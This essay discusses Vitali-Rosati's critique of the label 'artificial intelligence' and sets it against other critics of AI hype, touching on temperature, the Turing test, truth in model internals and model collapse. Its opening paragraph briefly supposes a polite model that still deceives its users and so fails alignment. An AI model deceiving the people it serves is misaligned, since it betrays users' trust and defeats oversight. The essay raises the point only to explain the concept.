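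In AI safety, alignment usually means more than this: it concerns whether a system pursues the aims people intend, including when nobody is checking. A perfectly polite model could still deceive its users. The word "Western" is also a simplification. When OpenAI surveyed some of the people who did this work for its 2022 paper on the method, more of them were Filipino or Bangladeshi than American, although OpenAI wrote their instructions.

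Vitali-Rosati thinks society values this kind of intelligence highly, but he finds nothing rigorous in it and no concern for truth or logical argument. He compares it to bar-room talk. This is a fair description of what GPT-3's training rewarded. But since about 2024, developers have also trained models on mathematics and programming problems, where a program checks the answer and rewards the model only if the answer is right. His method still works, but a definition drawn from a current model would have to mention answers that pass a test.

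### His 2024 claims about ChatGPT

Vitali-Rosati wrote in April 2024 that ChatGPT passes the Turing test with ease. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, 2025) gave stronger evidence. Judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at once. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular kind of person, but only 36% of the time without that role. They picked GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Vitali-Rosati was right that language models could pass the test, but premature in saying so of ChatGPT, whose normal manner gave it away.

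He also wrote that ChatGPT can't apply formal rules or query structured data. This was already doubtful, because paying users had been able to use ChatGPT to write and run programs since 2023. *2025 Institute Lectures*, from DHSI, a summer school where he also spoke, includes a talk by Ichiro Fujinaga of McGill University on a music project that uses language models to translate plain questions into SPARQL, a formal language for querying databases. The database does the reliable part, as Vitali-Rosati could answer, but a valid query has to follow formal rules, and the user gets the answer.

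In the November post, Vitali-Rosati argues that language models can't have any notion of truth, in the sense of a match between a sentence and a fact, because they learn only how words relate to other words. But people write "Paris is in France" largely because it is, so those relations carry information about the world. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the internal vectors of large enough models separate simple true statements from false ones, and that altering these vectors could make a model treat a false statement as true. It is therefore too strong to call a notion of truth "impossible" for language models. Still, a model can have some internal trace of truth and write a falsehood anyway, as current models do, so readers have to check what it writes.

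### Using the models in research

Vitali-Rosati argues that studying language models can be science, but using them can't. He gives three reasons why using them isn't scientific: the output is random, the products are opaque, and people use the same product for every purpose. To people who say that ChatGPT "works well" for transcribing handwriting or marking up texts, he replies that a good result doesn't make a method scientific, just as getting a complicated sum right by luck doesn't make guessing scientific.

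Random sampling does make the output vary. With the four probabilities in the softmax example, two draws would give the same token about 57% of the time, and two runs of ten draws would match only about once in 300. But users can control the randomness with a setting called temperature. The program divides every score by this number before applying softmax. A temperature of 2 lowers the top token's probability from 70% to 54%, and a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 88%. At temperatures near zero, the program almost always picks the top token. The French developer Mistral AI associates low temperatures with deterministic behaviour and high ones with creativity.

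Vitali-Rosati gave a DHSI lecture in June 2025 on the temperature setting and a formal definition of creativity. Such a definition would need a second condition, because a very high temperature makes every token almost equally likely and turns the text into gibberish.

Science doesn't require determinism. Physicists have used random simulations since the 1940s, and doctors assign patients to treatments at random in clinical trials. Individual random outcomes differ, but the overall results should agree within a known margin. Taken strictly, Vitali-Rosati's rule could also exclude the research he approves of, because training a language model normally starts from random numbers.

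The opacity of commercial products is a better objection. A company can change its chatbot at any time, and then nobody can repeat earlier work done with it. Models with downloadable weights solve much of this problem, because a researcher can keep one version, record the settings and let others rerun or inspect it. Nobody fully understands those weights, so these models still don't meet Vitali-Rosati's demand that researchers be "fully aware" of how a tool works. But science has often managed with less understanding than that. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane explained its action in 1971.

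A researcher who uses one tool for everything can build a test for each job instead of a separate tool. Vitali-Rosati wrote the post for a Montréal workshop, CRIHN's *Workshop on AI & DH (Part 1)*. The programme lists Ludovic Moncla's talk, on evaluating how well language models pick out names in texts, just before his. Someone transcribing letters can do something similar by checking a sample by hand. If 20 characters in 1,000 are wrong, the error rate is 2%, and readers can judge whether that is good enough.

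His own team has since moved in this direction, with plans to use language models as well as study them. The Canada Research Chair in Digital Textualities' *The Canadian Research Chair in Digital Textualities @ Canadian Society for Digital Humanities* (2025) announced that the project on Greek epigrams would use the models to detect synonyms and narrative structures, because variation had turned out to go beyond a text's formal features. At the same conference, he was on a panel whose abstract says that good use depends on explainability, transparency and openness, a more moderate position than the one in the post. He was also due to take part in a March 2026 session on how the models change "criteria of validity" in the humanities, according to the Chair's *Searching and Understanding* (2026).

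These objections do not refute his view that results are not understanding, but that view matters more in some fields than in others. Language models now find proofs of open mathematical problems. Anyone with the training can check such a proof line by line, and a program can check it if it is written in a suitable formal language. A correct proof is valid even if its author found it by luck, but it may explain little. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by using a computer to check well over a thousand cases, and many mathematicians felt they had not learned why it was true. Similarly, a laboratory test can show that a new molecule binds to its target without showing why.

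Nothing comparable exists for marking up a text. Scholars who prepare digital editions tag people, places and so on, and a program can verify that every tag is permitted and properly closed, but not that "Paris" in a given line is the city rather than the Trojan prince. If a language model gets this wrong, the file still passes, and only someone who reads the line will notice. The people who told Vitali-Rosati that ChatGPT "works well" would have to explain how they know, which for a large edition could mean doing much of the reading they had hoped to avoid.

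## How he differs from other critics of AI hype

Many other writers object to how people talk about AI. Most of them share Vitali-Rosati's view that the label is vague, but they have different reasons for objecting. None of those discussed here is replying to him.

### What is wrong with the label

The French philosopher Anne Alombert, in *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?* (2025), treats the term "artificial intelligence" as a symptom of anthropomorphism. She groups it with "smart cities" and "machine learning", which also attribute to devices abilities once reserved for people. She takes this diagnosis from two earlier philosophers, Gilbert Simondon and Georges Canguilhem. Simondon criticised the myth of the robot as a double of man, with a soul and a life of its own, although people design it, build it and use it. Canguilhem said in 1980 that phrases such as "artificial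 brain" began as legitimate models in research and ended up in advertising, where they hid the decision-makers behind an anonymous machine.

Vagueness alone doesn't explain the harm in Canguilhem's last point. If a bank says that "the AI" refused a loan, the customer doesn't know whom to argue with. But a clearer label wouldn't necessarily help, since banks could already say that "the computer" refused it.

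The engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer applies the complaint to other critics. In February 2025, before a government summit on AI, several French organisations signed an appeal that blamed AI for, among other things, helping austerity to undermine social justice. In *Faut-il critiquer l'IA ?*, Bortzmeyer (2025) says he generally agrees with these groups but thinks they share the promoters' mistake of believing in a distinct thing called "AI" that breaks with the rest of computing. He points out that French governments were damaging public services by moving them online well before ChatGPT, citing an official report on the website for residence permits.

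Bortzmeyer's criticism is close to that of Vitali-Rosati's *Éloge du bug*, which uses Word and Zoom as examples. But Bortzmeyer would rather criticise digital technology as a whole, while Vitali-Rosati says in a footnote to the April 2024 article that the word "digital" (*numérique*) has the same fault as "AI". Vitali-Rosati still holds a research chair in Digital Textualities, which suggests that he finds some vague words usable.

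Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, are more concerned with who gets hurt. Their book *The AI Con* (2025) describes how Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters in January 2020. A search of 49 million photos had matched his driving licence to a frame from a video of someone else's theft. In 2023, after another false match, Porcha Woodruff spent eleven hours in custody while eight months pregnant.

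According to the review in Inside Story, Bender and Hanna want labels that describe a system's purpose. In the Williams case, "AI identified him" sounds like a finding, while "a program looked for similar faces among 49 million photos" makes readers wonder how many innocent people look similar. If the program wrongly matched only one photo in a million, it would still produce about 49 false matches. But "facial recognition" is already a specific label, and the detectives still trusted the result.

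In the encyclopedia entry *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) goes further than Vitali-Rosati. She argues that protein folding, chess, translation and chatbots depend on separate systems, each built for its purpose, and that giving them a single name creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly. Her argument holds for chess engines and protein-folding programs, but not for large language models, since one model can do many jobs.

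Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also divide up the label "AI", but to sort what works from what doesn't. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), they imagine a world where "vehicle" is the only word for any means of transport. People there argue about whether vehicles harm the environment without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means lorries. English speakers avoid this confusion because they also have narrower words.

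Their most important distinction is between generative AI and predictive AI, which forecasts things such as who will commit a crime or do well in a job. They find generative AI unreliable but often useful, and they think that much predictive AI doesn't work and perhaps never will. Even an accurate prediction can lead to a bad decision. In one well-known case, a model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. This was because doctors gave the patients with asthma intensive care, but a hospital relying on the model might have sent them home.

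Vitali-Rosati rejects the phrase "generative AI", which Narayanan and Kapoor find useful. His method would still help with the pneumonia model. Someone using it would ask the model's makers what definition of risk it implements, and they would have to answer "the chance of dying after the usual treatment", which exposes the flaw. But his method doesn't show how often such a model is wrong, and a hospital needs to know that before buying one.

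### What people have that machines lack

Alombert, like Vitali-Rosati, wants to stop comparing people with machines. In the conversation *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine, 2026), she says that intelligence has been artificial since people first shaped flint, because humans have always thought with tools. To her, asking whether an algorithm is intelligent makes as little sense as asking whether a chair is sitting or standing.

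Following Simondon and the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, though, she says that people have an ability of their own to "de-automate", which means breaking with habit and creating something new, improbable and singular. She fears that algorithms will make culture uniform because they predict what is most probable.

Vitali-Rosati could ask her to define "improbable". A language model at a high temperature routinely produces improbable sentences, so she must mean improbable sentences that are also worth having, and those are much harder to define.

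Her fear about culture has better support. She cites an article in *Nature* on models trained on the output of earlier models, where rare material tends to disappear first. Suppose one word in a thousand is "quill", and a new model learns from 1,000 words that the old one produced at random. The chance that "quill" never appears is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and if it doesn't appear, the new model can't reproduce it. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that keeping the original texts in the training data prevents this collapse, so the danger comes from how companies train their models rather than from prediction itself.

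Both philosophers draw on Plato's *Phaedrus*. Alombert uses the myth of an Egyptian king who fears that writing will weaken people's memory. Vitali-Rosati uses Socrates' complaint that the sophists play with words without first defining them.

Bender questions describing thought as computation. She calls "the brain is a computer" a metaphor, like earlier comparisons of the brain to hydraulic machinery in the seventeenth century and to a piano in the nineteenth. She also takes up a criticism by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues of "makeism", the belief that people can rebuild cognition on a computer and would understand it by doing so or, in some versions, only by doing so.

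Vitali-Rosati comes close to the last version when he quotes Knuth's remark that science is what people can teach to a computer. But he treats a program as a test of one possible definition and doesn't expect it to copy a mind. Van Rooij and colleagues also defend using computer models in this limited way.

### Bonanni's letter to Cochoy

A French dispute from 2025 shows the risk of blurring the line between people and machines. In June, Franck Cochoy, a sociologist of markets in Toulouse, published an essay in the online review *AOC* that called for welcoming AI "among humans". In September, the essayist Nicolas Bonanni replied on lundi.am with an open letter, *Les êtres humains sont-ils des machines comme les autres ?* (2025). According to Bonanni, Cochoy argued that refusing to grant machines the same kind of intelligence as people is a prejudice comparable to racism and sexism. Bonanni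 accuses social scientists who argue this way of doing AI's marketing.

Bonanni distinguishes four senses of "intelligence": a stock of knowledge, the ability to understand, effective action, and an ethical way of living with one's surroundings. Cochoy borrows the neuroscientist Anil Seth's definition of intelligence as the ability to reach goals in many environments. Bonanni says this definition covers only effective action and the data processing behind it, and that calculating machines count as intelligent only on such a definition. He traces it to Hobbes, who reduced reason to calculation, and to economists' picture of people as calculators of gain and loss.

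On this view, the comparison doesn't raise machines to the level of people but lowers people to the level of machines. Anyone who accepts it can also become obsolete, as Bonanni thinks Garry Kasparov did when a computer beat him at chess. Bonanni adds that women have little to gain from AI, since the jobs they hold are three times as exposed to automation as men's. (In the International Labour Organization's 2025 figures, the gap is nearly threefold in rich countries but about twofold worldwide.)

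Bonanni doesn't mention Vitali-Rosati, but some of this could apply to him. He too lists the claim that people are superior to machines alongside older claims about women, other races and animals. Bonanni also blames the sociologist Bruno Latour for teaching researchers to mix people and objects, and Vitali-Rosati relies on a similar thinker, Karen Barad. Following Barad, he writes that the concept of variation emerges from a mixture of poems, programming languages, machines and the researchers' physical and mental state.

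But Vitali-Rosati doesn't draw Cochoy's conclusion. His list is about how people have defined themselves, and he never says that machines are victims or asks anyone to welcome them. In the same article, he complains that the capitalist world cares only about applications. A person can deny that humans have a secret essence without deciding who should have rights. Latour's followers don't all agree with Cochoy. Venturini, in *Bruno Latour and Artificial Intelligence*, uses Latour's theory to argue that AI can exist only with the support of human assistants, and sees the danger in an exploitative attention economy.

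Vitali-Rosati has a harder time answering the charge that he reduces intelligence to calculation. He calls a definition good only if it is clear, formal and unambiguous, and he dismisses the rest as vague and ideological. Two of Bonanni's senses of "intelligence", understanding and living ethically with one's surroundings, may never be defined formally, and Bonanni thinks ambiguity is part of what the word means.

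Vitali-Rosati could reply that he wants many definitions of intelligence, and that stating one exactly shows what it leaves out. That is a good answer to anyone who treats a single definition as the whole of intelligence, but it won't satisfy readers who think some things are best said imprecisely.

Bonanni's position also has a weakness. He accepts that animals are intelligent, but puts machines in a separate category because living beings are born and have dignity, while people make machines for a purpose. However, dignity doesn't depend on intelligence, since people can object to battery farms without proving that hens understand anything. His case against the AI companies would therefore still hold if a machine were found to understand, a possibility that Vitali-Rosati's case against corporate logic already allows for.

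### What they want people to do

| Critic | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Alombert | Build systems that support collective judgement; stop chatbots from saying "I" |
| Bortzmeyer | Drop the term or use it with care; criticise digital technology as a whole |
| Bender and Hanna | Name systems by their purpose; challenge and ridicule inflated claims |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Check which kinds of system work; make institutions resilient |
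| Bonanni | Boycott AI; obstruct new data centres; mock its promoters |
| Vitali-Rosati | Write formal definitions; learn to read the algorithms |

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their policy in an April 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades because organisations adopt inventions more slowly than laboratories produce them. They would rather prepare institutions to withstand accidents and misuse than try to restrict powerful models to a few organisations. Their advice depends more on a forecast than the others' does, and would need revision if adoption turned out to be much faster.

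Vitali-Rosati asks more of individuals than the other critics do. In the April article, he says nobody can talk about AI without knowing the difference between a transformer and a convolutional network, an older design used mainly for images. This is reasonable advice for scholars who write about AI, but it wouldn't have helped Robert Williams, who needed the police to check the facial recognition match before they came to his house.

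Vitali-Rosati's views on the wider digital world are closest to Alombert's. He told *Usbek & Rica*, in the interview quoted by the Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities, that people need several paradigms for interpreting the world. Alombert gives working examples of alternatives, such as Wikipedia, where contributors debate and correct one another's text under public rules. Another is Tournesol, a collaborative platform that recommends videos by how citizens rate them on criteria such as clarity and reliability, rather than by number of views.

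### The case for keeping the term

Without the term "artificial intelligence", historians would need another name for the field whose members worked on chess, translation and theorem proving. Bender herself says that the term names a research field, with a major conference that dates from 1969 and several "AI winters", periods when disappointed funders withdrew their money. Mermet (2024), reviewing a book on AI for the French computing society's bulletin, complains that television programmes often reduce AI to generative AI, which makes sense as a complaint only if the term already has a wider meaning.

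Bender objects that the name was marketing from the start. When John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1955, he needed a title that would cover their varied projects, appeal to a funder and distinguish their work from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. This explains why he chose the term, but it doesn't determine what the term means seventy years later.

The proposal also contained a conjecture that any feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". Apart from the ambition to build a mind, this is very close to Vitali-Rosati's definition model. His work on the Greek epigrams therefore has a place in the field's history, and the project is even called *Intelligence artificielle littéraire*.

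The public also needs a broad term, as lawmakers did for the AI Act. *IA générative et démocratie* (Helberger, de Vreese and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Council of Europe, examines the benefits and risks of generative AI in public debate and democratic processes. "Large language model" wouldn't cover a fake video of a candidate, for example.

The Office québécois de la langue française's definition of *modèle d'intelligence artificielle*, like the AI Act's definition, doesn't mention human minds. It describes an AI model roughly as a program based on learned algorithms that makes decisions, generates language or predicts results.

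Vitali-Rosati could point out that this definition leaves out expert systems, whose rules people write by hand, although the field has always included them. Historians and the public would then use the same term for different things. He could still let historians keep the term as a proper name, just as astronomers keep "planetary nebula" for clouds of gas that have nothing to do with planets. However, many people who hear "artificial intelligence" don't realize that the name is misleading, as astronomers do with "planetary nebula".

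Vitali-Rosati offers the public no replacement term, because "definition model" describes a way of doing research and can't be used to criticize a chatbot. The practical course is to keep "AI" as a heading and say each time which system is meant and what it does. The slides of *L'IA n'existe pas* give an example from August 2025, when a French minister had just announced compulsory "AI courses" in two school years. Bortzmeyer asked what they would cover. Teachers need to know whether to prepare lessons on chatbots, statistics or the history of computing.
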